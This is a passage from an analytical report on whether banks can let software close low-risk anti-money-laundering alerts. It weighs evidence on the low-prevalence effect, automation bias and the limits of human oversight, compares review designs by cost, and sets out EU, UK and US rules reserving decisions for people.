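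Bank of America would have struggled to send every alert to a person, and doing so would have made its queue longer. In 2024, according to Crowley and Priamursky, it had a backlog of 200,000 system-generated alerts with no investigator assigned. At an hour each, they would have kept about 110 people busy for a year. No software had cleared these alerts, but while they waited, the bank knew no more about what was in them than if software had cleared them.

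## What human review adds

The case for automatic clearing depends on human review adding little to a low-risk alert. The examples so far have mostly used an invented figure of 80% for the share of alerts that matter that reviewers catch. People can do much worse when what they are looking for is rare, and they need time to find information the model doesn't have.

### What a person can bring to an alert

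When the restaurant owner makes four cash deposits of $9,500, a reviewer can phone the branch and learn that a stranger always accompanies the owner and does the talking. The reviewer can also ask the owner for till receipts, or notice that two other businesses with similar deposits gave the same phone number, a link that no rule covers. A reviewer who notices an empty field may also realise that the model is working from broken data. The reviewer's decision then becomes a label for training and testing the next model.

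A bank can get labels and a fair chance of noticing broken data by reviewing only a random sample of alerts. But a phone call helps only with the alert it is about, so the value of reviewing every low-risk alert depends largely on whether reviewers look beyond the file. A bank can check this by reading a few hundred closed alerts and counting the reviewer comments that contain a fact the model didn't have. If there are almost none, the reviewers are mostly repeating the model's work on the same data.

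Reviewers may also be less independent than they seem. For *Rethinking Experts’ Perceptions in Money Laundering Risk Assessment*, Ogbeide, Thomson and colleagues surveyed 1,497 experts and interviewed nine. They found that experts often rely heavily on their own organisation's framework for responding to risk. A shared framework should make decisions more consistent, but any blind spot in it will affect both the reviewers and the model that learns from them. A shared framework doesn't end disagreement either. In FinTech Global's round-up, Areg Nzsdejan of Cardamon says that even experienced professionals disagree about why a risk rating is high.

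### Rare cases are easy to miss

Suppose again that three of the hypothetical bank's 6,000 lowest-scoring alerts deserve escalation. A reviewer who worked only on those 6,000 alerts would see an average of one that deserved escalation in every 2,000.

Most of the evidence on such work comes from visual search. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for a tool in cluttered images. People missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Psychologists call this tendency to miss rare targets more often the low-prevalence effect.

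Professionals also miss more cases when those cases are rare. According to *even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, researchers slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into an urban hospital's normal work over nine months, and the radiologists there missed 30% of the cancers. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a session where half showed cancer. *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It* concludes that readers miss cancers at 1% prevalence that they find at 50%.

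The rarity of each type of target also matters. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a baggage-screening game in which players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Any one laundering method is rarer than laundering as a whole, so a reviewer with a good overall catch rate may still miss an unusual method.

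Someone reviewing an alert reads a file for several minutes and follows written steps, which is quite different from scanning an image for a few seconds. Comparing faces is closer to onboarding, where someone checks a customer against a passport photo. Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, cite an earlier experiment in which people missed a quarter of the mismatched faces when half the pairs were mismatches, and nearly half of them when 10% were. False documents are probably much rarer than that at a real checkpoint, so *You shall not pass*, a study of fake IDs, predicts that laboratory results will understate the errors. Growns, Dunn and colleagues (2022), in *The low prevalence effect in fingerprint comparison*, describe the same tendency to miss a larger share of mismatches when they are rare.

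These results would suggest a catch rate well below 80% for low-scoring alerts, but the effect may depend on whether reviewers get feedback. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) review earlier experiments in which the effect was weaker or absent when nobody told people whether their answers were right. In some classification tasks without feedback it reversed, and people started counting doubtful examples as real when real ones became rarer. Bank reviewers seldom learn whether they were right to close an alert, so rarity might lead them to escalate too much instead of too little. But the feedback they do get may be one-sided, because an investigator can complain about a pointless escalation, while a wrongly closed alert usually stays closed.

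People can miss rare targets more often than common ones even when they get no feedback. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), 60 people looked for a letter T among Ls in 1,420 displays, without feedback. Those who saw a T in 10% of displays missed it more often than those who saw one in half. After a quarter of the displays, the researchers asked whether people had been thinking about the task, and in most of their analyses mind wandering explained most of the effect. People whose minds had wandered also took longer to report that there was no T. A bank therefore can't assume that a reviewer who spent eight minutes on an alert was paying attention the whole time.

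Few remedies work. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several that failed, including making people wait before answering and showing them which parts of the image they had not yet looked at. The researchers instead mixed 50 searches with a known target into 250 ordinary ones, and showed people where the target was after each of the 50. People then found more of the real targets, with hardly any more false alarms, but the benefit was mostly limited to targets that resembled the planted ones.

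A bank that adds old cases to its reviewers' queue to measure their catch rate might therefore also raise that rate, though mainly for kinds of crime the bank already recognises. However, *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that bursts of frequent targets in an earlier experiment also increased false alarms, and Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, found no convincing evidence that planted tumours worked better than having two people read each scan.

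### When the model answers first

Reviewers often see the model's score or recommendation before they decide. This can lead to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on such output and discount information that contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort or if they viewed AI favourably.

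One way to measure automation bias is to record a person's decision before and after they see the machine's. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on this bias in pathology, describes a measure of how often people start with the right answer and change it to the machine's wrong one. A bank could do the same by asking reviewers to decide on a few hundred old alerts, showing them the model's scores, and letting them decide again.

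People can also trust a machine too little. In the experiments by Mueller and colleagues, Londoners judged 160 pairs of faces, 16 of them mismatches, with help from a face recognition system. The researchers told them that the system had been more than 99.9% accurate in similar tests, and it was right about every pair. Anyone who copied its answers would have had a perfect score, but nobody got one. Because the system made no errors, this experiment can't show whether people would have caught any. An earlier study that the researchers cite deliberately included system errors. Most people did better with the system's help than they had alone, but the average person with help still did far worse than the system by itself, because people missed its errors and overturned many of its correct answers.

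American Banker's *Another potential AI problem* reports a survey of 230 US bank professionals by the compliance company Wolters Kluwer. Asked which human factor posed the greatest risk to their AI safety framework, 34% chose automation bias, more than chose any other answer. The survey shows that bankers are worried about automation bias, but it doesn't measure the bias itself.

The money mule model at OCBC shows how the bias could distort a bank's own figures. Zhang and colleagues report that three full-time analysts used the system for a month, and a language model wrote an explanation of each alert. The analysts said these explanations "provide clear guidance into why an alert is classified as higher risk". They also confirmed a much larger share of alerts than under the old rules. The alerts may well have been better, but reading why an alert is suspicious may also persuade people to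 confirm it, and the figures don't separate the two effects. The bank could separate them by hiding the explanations for a random half of the alerts.

*Dynamic Trust Modulation and Human Oversight in AI Driven AML Systems*, a literature review, finds a critical gap in research on how analysts make decisions when they work with such systems. Until that research exists, a bank has to rely on results from other fields and on its own blind tests.

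### Models against existing software and analysts

Most published comparisons test a new model against older software, which doesn't show whether the model is better than a person. In one of the most detailed, *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?*, Federal Reserve staff members Allen and Hatfield (2025) compared language models with fuzzy matching, the standard way to measure how similar two names are.

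The researchers paired each of 260 company names and 429 street addresses from US sanctions lists with four others: an exact copy, a plainly different one, a variant that referred to the same company or address, and a near miss that did not. In one of their fictitious examples, "ABC Int'l Limited" is the same company as "ABC International Ltd.", but "A&C International LLC" is not. Another language model helped write the variants and near misses. Each model tested judged all 2,756 pairs. On average, the larger models produced 92% fewer false positives than the best fuzzy matching method and found 11% more of the true matches.

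The gain is large, and newer models may do better. But half the pairs in the test were true matches, whereas almost none are at a bank. The test included no personal names, and its companies and addresses came from ten mostly Western countries, although the most common original languages on the US lists are Russian, Arabic, Chinese and Farsi. The larger models were more than 10,000 times slower than fuzzy matching. Allen and Hatfield therefore suggest letting simple software settle the obvious pairs and sending only the doubtful ones to a language model, which cut the time by 45% with no loss of accuracy.

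Huyut's test of sanctions alerts is closer to a reviewer's job, but it also compared the models only with rules. The models cleared some people who were on sanctions lists, and because no analysts took part, we don't know how many of them a human reviewer would have caught.

McKinsey compares AI with analysts in a report covered by The Tribune's *Agentic AI can cut banks’ transaction monitoring workload by up to 50%*. McKinsey says that banks have cut the human time spent on investigations by more than 40%, and that AI agents wrote more complete reports than analysts did, as measured against checklists. But a report can fill in every item on a checklist and still reach the wrong conclusion. A fair test would give analysts and the model the same alerts, whose outcomes are already established, and count each side's misses and needless escalations.

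### Green's case against relying on oversight

Ben Green (2021) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that human oversight can make matters worse, which is a warning for a bank that doubts its model and wants a person to approve each decision. Green reviewed 41 policy documents, some of which restrict fully automated decisions, while others call for human discretion or "meaningful" human involvement. All of these policies rely on people being able to tell when an algorithm is wrong, and Green finds that the great majority of the research suggests they can't do so reliably.

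Human reviewers often fail to correct an algorithm's mistakes. Police in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often depart from the advice of risk-scoring tools, but usually in ways that make the outcome worse. Explanations don't reliably help, because they can increase people's trust in a recommendation even when it is wrong. Reviewing an algorithm is also hard in itself, because institutions usually adopt one that predicts better than their staff and then ask the same staff to spot its mistakes.

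Green also concludes that oversight rules make flawed systems easier to adopt by creating a false sense of security, and that they shift blame from the people who chose the system to the people who operate it. After police in Detroit arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief and the technology companies blamed the officers' investigation. In Green's view, an institution should improve or stop using a system so poor that people must override it often.

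The argument applies very well when a reviewer quickly approves a model's recommendations. Suppose the hypothetical bank's model recommends closing 6,000 alerts a month and a reviewer spends 30 seconds approving each one. That takes 50 hours a month and produces 6,000 records of human decisions. Those records may reassure managers and examiners, although the reviewer had no time to check anything. When a missed case is discovered, the records will show that the reviewer approved closing it. If the bank openly cleared those alerts automatically, everyone could at least see that its safety depends on the model.

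The evidence comes mainly from courts, police work and laboratory experiments, so it may not transfer fully to compliance. Green also mentions an exception in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. The argument doesn't support automatic clearing by default either. Green wants public agencies to justify an algorithm in a written report before using it, include evidence that any proposed human oversight works, and submit the report to public review. A bank following this principle would have to test both its model and its reviewers before relying on either.

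### Making oversight work better

Green accepts that better design could help, and mentions one promising method, having people make a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's suggestion. For alerts, the bank can go further and hide the score altogether. The reviewer then decides whether the customer's behaviour is suspicious, which Green considers easier than judging whether a prediction is sound. Hiding the score avoids much of the criticism, but the reviewer loses any help the score might have provided.

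Giving reviewers fewer and harder alerts should help too. If 2% of 10,000 alerts matter and the model removes 6,000, including three that matter, the share that matters rises to 4.9% in the remaining 4,000. Research on rare targets suggests that reviewers would then miss fewer of the alerts that matter. But many of the experiments compare low target rates with a rate of 50%, so the benefit of going from 2% to 4.9% may be small.

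The evidence that giving reviewers more time helps is weaker. A reviewer can't check a payment history in 30 seconds, but *Stuck on Suggestions* describes the research on whether time pressure increases automation bias as inconclusive. Forcing people to slow down also failed to remove the low-prevalence effect. A bank can set a minimum time for each alert or a maximum number of alerts per day, but it should test whether the extra time increases the catch rate. More checking also uses up the savings. Patrick Hall of George Washington University gives American Banker the example of an AI agent that prepares loan documents in three minutes and a person who then spends 11 hours verifying them.

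Holding reviewers accountable can backfire if it applies only when they disagree with the model. Green thinks researchers should evaluate mechanisms such as requiring a written reason and a supervisor's approval to override an algorithm. These requirements may prevent careless overrides, but they also make agreement the easier choice. The experiment with 2,784 people suggests that even a little extra effort discourages corrections. A bank could avoid that problem by requiring an equally detailed reason for closing an alert and for escalating it.

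### Scattered errors and repeated ones

A model and a team of analysts can miss the same share of alerts, yet the model can let many more criminals escape. Suppose 200 criminals each trigger three alerts, and a different analyst reviews each alert. If every analyst has a 20% chance of missing a case and their errors are independent, the chance of missing all three alerts is 0.2³, or 0.8%, so on average fewer than two of the 200 criminals escape. Now suppose a model also misses 20% of the alerts, because it can't recognise one method that 40 of the criminals use. It misses every alert those 40 trigger, so they all escape however many alerts there are.

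Human errors are not really independent. *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target* reports that, in one condition, people who searched the same displays twice missed the same kind of target both times almost twice as often as random errors would predict (12.8% against 6.8%). Colleagues with the same training probably miss some of the same things too. But people also know different things, and a team's members would have to be remarkably alike to repeat a mistake as consistently as a model does.

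In Huyut's test, DeepSeek's model made most of its errors on dates of birth. Google's Gemma model missed 17 people, and in 11 of those cases it treated a changed word order or a typing error as a different name. Sending a match to a reviewer whenever either model escalates it should therefore catch some people whom one model alone would clear, but reviewers will have more work. A reviewer isn't always a good backup, because people and models can find the same cases difficult. Mueller and colleagues note that people and face recognition systems tend to make errors on the same pairs of faces.

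Repeated errors are easier to repair than isolated ones once someone finds them. If a sample shows that the model wrongly clears customers when their first and last names are swapped, the bank can search all its past clearances for the same pattern and correct the model. It can't search this way for a mistake an analyst made because they were tired. But Supradeep Appkionda of the compliance software company 4CRisk.ai, also in FinTech Global's round-up, warns that a small mistake repeated across thousands of transactions may go undetected for weeks or months.

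### Three ways to use reviewers at the hypothetical bank

As before, three of the 200 cases that matter each month are among the 6,000 lowest-scoring alerts, and a careful review costs $25 and catches 80% of cases. For the price of 4,000 careful reviews, the bank could give every alert a brief review at $10. Nobody knows how many cases a brief review would catch, so the 60% in the table is an assumption. The last row shows the cost of carefully reviewing every alert.

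| Design | Monthly cost | Cases caught | Cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review all 10,000 briefly | $100,000 | 120 | 80 |
| Review 4,000 carefully | $100,000 | 158 | 42 |
| Review 4,000 carefully, plus a quality sample of 500 | $112,500 | 158 | 42 |
| Review all 10,000 carefully | $250,000 | 160 | 40 |

Brief reviews of all 10,000 alerts would have to catch 79% of cases, almost as many as careful reviews do, to match the result of carefully reviewing only 4,000. Carefully reviewing the other 6,000 as well would cost another $150,000 and catch about two more cases. On these assumptions, human review of the low-scoring alerts adds little, and spreading reviewers across all 10,000 makes the bank worse at finding crime.

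The quality sample barely changes the table because it catches only 0.2 extra cases a month on average. At $50,000 each, those are worth $10,000, so the sample nearly pays for its $12,500 cost before the bank learns anything from it. The sample is most useful when something breaks. Suppose a data fault gives low scores to another 57 cases that matter, and the system clears 60 of the 200. Without the sample, the only sign would be a fall in reviewers' escalations of real cases from 158 to 112, which managers might take as good news. With it, reviewers would find about four wrongly cleared alerts in the first month and could look for what those alerts have in common.

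The concentrated design can compare well with brief review of every alert even when its model is bad. Reviewing 4,000 alerts carefully catches more cases than reviewing all 10,000 briefly, as long as the model clears fewer than 50 of the 200 cases that deserve escalation. At 50, the two designs catch equally many cases, but one in 120 cleared alerts would deserve escalation, about 13 times the limit under the cost rule. The comparison alone would still give the bank no reason to change the model.

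## Decisions the law reserves for people

Even if a bank can show that a model misses very few cases, the law may still require a person to take part in the decision. The most specific rule is in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2024), which will apply directly in every member state from July 10, 2027. Article 76(5) allows firms to make decisions with automated systems, including AI, on three conditions:

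- The system uses only data that the firm obtained through customer due diligence, which includes monitoring the customer's transactions.
- Certain decisions have "meaningful human intervention" to ensure that they are accurate and appropriate.
- The customer can get an explanation of the decision and challenge it, except in relation to a SAR.

A person must intervene in decisions to accept or refuse a customer, to end a relationship, to carry out or refuse an occasional transaction (one outside any continuing relationship), and to increase or decrease the extent of due diligence. The requirement may also cover decisions to continue a relationship, but the phrase "enter or refuse to enter into or maintain" is ambiguous on this point.

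The list in Article 76 appears to include approving a low-risk new customer, but it does not include closing an alert. Article 76 is a data protection provision, so its list consists mainly of decisions that change how a firm treats a customer, and it doesn't rank decisions by how much crime a mistake would let through. A bank might have expected the opposite, since an approval gives the customer what they asked for and a wrongly closed alert can let a crime continue.

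### What counts as human intervention

The regulation doesn't define "meaningful human intervention". The closest guide is the 2018 guidance from European data protection authorities on automated decisions under the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law. Under that guidance, human oversight should be more than a token gesture. The person should have the authority and competence to change the decision, and consider all the relevant data. Someone who approves a model's recommendation every 30 seconds would not meet that standard.

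The law is less clear on whether a person must intervene in every case or only has to be available if the customer objects. The wording favors intervention in every case, because the condition applies to "any decision" on the list and customers have a separate right to challenge decisions. The list also includes approvals, which would be pointless if people had to step in only after a complaint, since a customer whose application succeeds has no reason to object.

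Two arguments support a looser reading. First, one of the regulation's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, envisages that firms will use automated decision-making as set out in Article 22 of the GDPR. Article 22 covers decisions with no real human involvement, and few of those would remain if a person had to look at every new customer. Second, the strict reading leads to odd results. Every exchange at an airport machine that changes dollars into euros is an occasional transaction, so a person would have to take part in each one.

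A recital can help to interpret an article but can't override it, so a bank should plan for the strict reading until a court or supervisor accepts the looser one. An app-based bank that accepts 15,000 low-risk customers a month would need 1,250 hours to check them at five minutes each, or about eight full-time staff. Having one manager approve batches of 500 names would save most of that time, but a manager who never sees the applicants' data can't judge whether any single approval is correct.

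A bank can also refuse someone without anyone making a decision. If Ahmed Hassan never manages to upload proof of his date of birth, the bank never opens his account and his application has in effect failed. A person should review applications that have waited for, say, 30 days, and either help the applicant or confirm the refusal.

The distinction between a continuing relationship and an occasional transaction also becomes more important. The decision to carry out a transfer is on the list when a worker sends €1,500 abroad through a money transfer shop where he is not a regular customer, but not when he sends the same amount from a bank account he has had for years, even if the risk of crime is the same. Many firms now make this distinction by their own methods, according to the National Law Review's *EU Anti-Money Laundering Authority Finalises Three Technical Standards on AML/CFT Requirements*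 (2026). The standards, which went to the European Commission for adoption in October, would give all firms the same criteria.

### How the regulation affects alerts

If "maintain" covers decisions to keep a customer, closing an alert could arguably count as one. The argument is weak for an ordinary alert, because the reviewer who looks at the restaurant's cash deposits is deciding whether anyone should investigate, and nobody has proposed closing the account. It is stronger when the bank has already filed three SARs on a customer and the next alert is part of a review of whether to end the relationship. A person should decide whether to close alerts of that kind.

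A system can also make a listed decision as a side effect of closing an alert. If it also lowers the customer's risk rating, and the bank then checks the customer less often, the system has decreased the extent of due diligence. Muting a monitoring rule for one customer for a year probably has the same legal effect, because ongoing monitoring is a due diligence measure. A bank that wants to close alerts without human review should therefore limit the system to closing them.

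The limit on data is harder to satisfy. Under Article 69(2), a firm must assess transactions against any relevant fact it knows or possesses. Suppose another bank has warned the restaurant's bank about the owner through an information-sharing partnership that the regulation allows. The system arguably may not use the warning, because it did not come from the bank's own due diligence, but Article 69(2) still requires the bank to consider it. The bank can comply with both provisions by sending every alert on such a customer to a reviewer.

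Training a triage model raises a similar problem. Its labels come largely from past SARs, which the regulation covers in a different chapter from due diligence. A bank could argue that a SAR is only its own conclusion from due diligence data. That is reasonable, but the regulation doesn't settle the question, so a bank should ask its supervisor before building a system that depends on the answer.

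Firms must also keep a record of each assessment, including the information they considered and the result, even when they report nothing. They must keep it for five years after the relationship ends, so the record of an alert on a new customer who stays for 20 years could be kept for 25. At the hypothetical bank, automatic clearing would create 72,000 such records a year. A score of 0.01% does not record "the information and circumstances considered", so the bank would need to store the data the model received, the model's version and the reason for closing. It would need the same details to investigate a missed case, so the legal duty adds little work for a bank that samples properly.

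The right to an explanation is of little use to customers whose transactions trigger alerts. Firms are not allowed to tell a customer that they have assessed the customer's transactions for suspicion, so most customers will never know there was an alert to ask about. A bank therefore can't rely on complaints to discover its system's mistakes.

When a firm has a suspicion to report, its compliance officer must send the report to the authorities. Whether software could form that suspicion is partly a legal question and partly a moral one.

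### AMLA's condition for closing alerts

In June, AMLA (2026), the EU's new anti-money-laundering authority, opened a consultation on draft guidelines for monitoring customers after onboarding. According to the law firm CMS's summary, *AMLA publishes draft guidelines on ongoing monitoring under Article 26(5) AMLR* (2026), firms should close alerts automatically only in cases that, "following automated analysis", do not indicate suspicious or unusual activity or other material risks of money laundering or terrorist financing.

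AMLA published the final guidelines on December 2, according to *AMLA wants firms to notice when ownership changes* (Abbott Pugh, 2026). A bank should follow the final wording on automatic closing, which may differ from the draft.

The draft condition looks circular, because the system that closes alerts also performs the analysis that determines which ones it may close. Suppose a fault makes the hypothetical bank's model score every alert as zero. The model closes all 10,000 alerts in a month, including the 200 that should be escalated, and still meets the condition because its own analysis found nothing suspicious.

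The condition is stricter if "do not indicate" refers to the facts of the case rather than the system's score, because an examiner could then review the file on a closed alert and find that it did indicate suspicious activity. Bank of America was not subject to this rule, but its 20-point threshold shows how much the two readings differ. Every group of alerts below 20 points meets the condition if the score is the test, but the threshold fails badly if the facts are, because so many of the groups just below it would have required a SAR. The factual reading is more plausible, since a condition that every system meets automatically would be pointless.

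But that reading could be very strict. The system raised the alert because something looked unusual, and a low score doesn't change that. The restaurant's four large cash deposits are still unusual even if 9,999 out of 10,000 such alerts are harmless. They stop being unusual only when the system finds an explanation, such as the same deposits last July. On this reading, a bank may automatically close an alert it can explain, but not one that is merely unlikely to matter. A name match fits the condition well when the customer's verified date of birth conflicts with every date on the list.

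The strict reading may cost less than it seems. Suppose the system can find an explanation for 3,500 of the 6,000 alerts that the hypothetical bank wants to clear. Reviewing the other 2,500 costs $62,500 a month. If 0.05% of them deserve escalation and reviewers catch 80% of those, they find one case a month, which saves the bank $50,000. The strict reading therefore costs the bank a net $12,500 a month. If a missed case costs more than $62,500, reviewing these alerts saves money anyway.

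The words "other material ML/TF risk indicators" also help to avoid the circularity, because a bank can list the indicators before it runs the model. The list might include a payment to a high-risk country, a politically exposed customer or an earlier SAR. An alert with any of these would go to a person whatever its score, and an auditor could check this without understanding the model.

Elsewhere in the draft, AMLA wanted firms to test their monitoring regularly and to document and validate any material change to its logic. It said their reviews should use evidence such as the results of past escalations and SARs. That evidence leaves out alerts the system closed, so a bank would still need to sample those for quality checks.

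### How lawyers and the industry responded

Lawyers have read the draft as allowing firms to use algorithms for monitoring, with responsibilities attached. PayTechLaw's *AMLA Consults on Guidelines for the Ongoing Monitoring of Business Relationships* (2026) stresses that firms remain accountable and "cannot simply rely on algorithmic outcomes". It adds that firms should not adopt a vendor's default settings without validating them, or use an outside system for material monitoring decisions if they don't understand well enough how it works.

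The Electronic Money Association, a payments industry trade body, accepts in its *EMA response to Consultation Paper on the Draft Guidelines on ongoing monitoring* (2026) that a firm should be able to explain and challenge a tool's outputs, assumptions and limitations. But it argues that a firm should not need the source code, the model's parameters or the training data, which vendors keep secret.

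The association is right about the source code, since a bank can measure missed cases without it. But a bank that doesn't know what kinds of customers are in a model's training data will struggle to recognize cases unlike any in that data. The vendor could solve much of this problem by describing the data by country, business type and date, without handing it over.

The association also objects to the word "materially", which the draft uses several times without defining it, and warns that national authorities will interpret it differently. The objection also applies to automatic closing, which the association doesn't discuss. One supervisor might consider a single payment to a high-risk country a material indicator, while another might want to see a pattern. AMLA could reduce the uncertainty by asking firms to set and justify a maximum rate of missed cases, which would also give examiners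 something to test.

Smaller firms mostly wanted lighter requirements. The association asked AMLA to confirm that AI tools are optional, and Accountancy Europe's *AMLA consultation on ongoing monitoring* (2026) asked for rules better suited to small accounting practices. PayTechLaw reports that the draft already let smaller firms use manual processes, as long as those processes worked.

AMLA did not give the industry everything it asked for. The association wanted it to delete a requirement that monitoring be able to detect sanctions evasion, arguing that the regulation doesn't demand this and that name screening is the main control. The final guidelines still expect monitoring to detect evasion through intermediaries and ownership structures, as Abbott Pugh reports. They also expect it to detect networks that may be hiding ownership or control. A system that assesses one alert at a time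 is poorly suited to this. If 12 companies with the same hidden owner each raise one small alert, the system may close each alert correctly on its own facts but fail to detect the connection.

The final guidelines also list a change in ownership as an event that may trigger a customer review. An automatic clearance that relies on an earlier explanation should expire when ownership changes, since a new owner may have a different reason for the same deposits.

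Buying the system from a vendor doesn't transfer the legal duty. In November, AMLA proposed separate guidelines on outsourcing and outside tools, including screening software. According to Arthur Cox's *AMLA Consults On AML Outsourcing, Reliance And Third-Party Arrangements* (2026), their main principle is that a firm may outsource the work but remains responsible for compliance. The consultation runs until February 26, 2027.

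### Whether a clearance significantly affects anyone

The GDPR already applies, and it protects individuals, not companies. Article 22 restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A firm may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, a law with suitable safeguards authorizes it, or the person explicitly consents. When the firm relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention and contest the decision.

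In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice interpreted Article 22 of the GDPR broadly in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Under SCHUFA's argument, the agency would not have to explain the score, and the lender could not explain it because it had not calculated it.

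The same reasoning could apply to a bank that buys risk scores from a vendor and closes accounts when the scores are high. Having an analyst review each case before closure wouldn't necessarily help, because if analysts nearly always follow the score, a court could find that the score was the real decision. A bank would have a better defense if it could show how often its analysts disagreed with the model and what they based their decisions on.

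A clearance is different because it usually changes nothing for the customer. The restaurant owner's account works as it did before, and the owner probably never learns about the alert. That is unlikely to count as a significant effect, so Article 22 probably doesn't restrict closing ordinary alerts automatically. Opening an account has a legal effect because it creates a contract, but the customer asked for that contract, so the exception for contracts may apply.

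Article 22 is a poor way to protect other people whom a wrong clearance can harm. If a system clears an alert on a money mule, the next fraud victim may lose their savings. The victim's interests matter when a bank decides how serious a miss is. But Article 22 concerns decisions about a person, and the bank made its decision about the mule, perhaps before the victim had sent any money.

A stronger objection is that automatic clearance can disadvantage the customers it doesn't clear. Suppose the system clears 70% of alerts on customers born in the country but only 30% of alerts on migrants, although both groups are equally likely to deserve escalation. Each clearance is harmless to the person who gets it, but migrants face more questions and longer delays. If the bank holds a salary payment for a week while an alert awaits review, the effect could well be significant. The EU's new anti-money-laundering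 regulation separately forbids decisions that lead to discriminatory outcomes on the basis of sensitive data such as ethnicity or religion. A bank should therefore compare clearance rates between groups of customers as well as count missed cases.

Article 22 also covers a gap in Article 76(5). AMLA's draft let firms temporarily suspend or restrict a customer's transactions when they could not get updated information. The Electronic Money Association pointed out that the draft set no maximum duration. Article 76(5)'s list does not clearly include suspensions, because the customer relationship continues. But a suspension that keeps someone from paying rent for a month significantly affects them by ordinary standards, so a system should not impose such a restriction without human involvement unless a GDPR exception applies.

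In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 in its Digital Omnibus package. Under the proposal, a firm could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. That would make automatic account opening easier to justify under the GDPR, but it would not remove the separate requirement for human intervention in Article 76(5).

### The United States

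The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22, and its anti-money-laundering rules don't separate decisions a machine may make from those it may not. A bank must file a SAR when it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect certain crimes. It must also appoint someone to run its compliance program and have the program independently tested. When it opens an account, it must be able to form a reasonable belief that it knows who the customer is. None of these rules requires a person to read each alert or approve each low-risk customer.

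Regulators have encouraged banks to experiment. In a joint statement in December 2018, FinCEN and the federal banking agencies wrote that a failed pilot would not in itself lead to criticism. They added that if an AI system found suspicious activity that a bank's existing process had missed, they would not automatically assume that the process was deficient. A silent run may well reveal that reviewers have been closing alerts they should have escalated, and a bank that feared punishment for this would have a reason not to do the run.

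Record-keeping requirements are also lighter in the United States. In October 2025, FinCEN told institutions that they don't have to document a decision not to file a SAR, whereas an EU firm will have to keep such a record for years. An American bank that didn't document these decisions could clear alerts and leave very little for anyone to check, so it should keep the records anyway for its own testing.

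The 2026 guidance from US bank regulators on managing models isn't enforceable, so in practice the limits come from orders such as the one against Community Federal. An American bank therefore has more freedom to automate than a European one, but less certainty about what examiners will accept. FinCEN's April 2026 proposal to reform anti-money-laundering programs could change some of these duties.

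For low-risk customers, the American approach makes better use of reviewers. The EU's rule may require a bank to use eight people's time each month to review applicants who are nearly all harmless, when those people could investigate harder cases. The European approach protects customers better when a bank wants to refuse them or close their accounts. A rule that required human review of unfavorable decisions and sample testing of favorable ones would keep most of that protection and take much less staff time.

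### The United Kingdom

Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR. It treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in making it, and anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision relied on profiling. Firms may make significant decisions this way if they inform the person affected, let them comment on and contest the result, and provide human intervention on request. Stricter limits apply when the decision uses sensitive data, such as information about health or religion.

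A British bank can probably open low-risk accounts automatically, because an approved customer is unlikely to ask for a person to review the decision. Closing an ordinary alert probably isn't a significant decision in Britain, as in the EU.

British rules assign one later step to a named person, the firm's nominated officer. When an employee reports a suspicion internally, this officer must consider the report and decide whether there are grounds to tell the authorities. That duty begins with the internal report, so it doesn't require anyone to read an alert that a system has closed. A&O Shearman's *UK JMLSG Final Amendments To Part 1 of AML/CFT Guidance* describes recent changes to the financial industry's own guidance on the officer's position, the monitoring of controls, and customers' requests for their data after a report. None of these changes concerns automatic closing.

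In the table, "reserved" means a person must take part, and "conditional" means a system may decide alone if the firm meets certain requirements. "Unaddressed" means no rule deals specifically with automating the decision, so only the firm's general duties apply. No decision is marked "permitted", because none of the three jurisdictions lets firms automate a decision unconditionally. The EU column uses the strict reading of Article 76(5) and AMLA's draft condition for alerts.

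| Decision | EU from July 2027 | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close an ordinary money laundering alert | Conditional | Unaddressed | Unaddressed |
| Close a possible sanctions match on an existing customer | Unaddressed | Unaddressed | Unaddressed |
| Accept a low-risk new customer | Reserved | Conditional | Unaddressed |
| Refuse a customer or end the relationship | Reserved | Conditional | Unaddressed |
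| Carry out or refuse an occasional transaction | Reserved | Conditional if the effect is significant | Unaddressed |
| Increase or decrease due diligence | Reserved | Conditional if the effect is significant | Unaddressed |
| Send a SAR | Reserved | Reserved | Unaddressed |

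## Ethical judgement and who answers for the decision

The law leaves banks fairly free to close ordinary alerts automatically, but the argument for doing so also depends on these cases needing no ethical judgement. People who think they do need it may mean that only a person can suspect someone, that customers deserve a decision on their own facts, that somebody has to weigh competing values, or that somebody has to take the blame. Each is a reason to involve people, but not always to have them read every alert.

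### Suspicion as a state of mind

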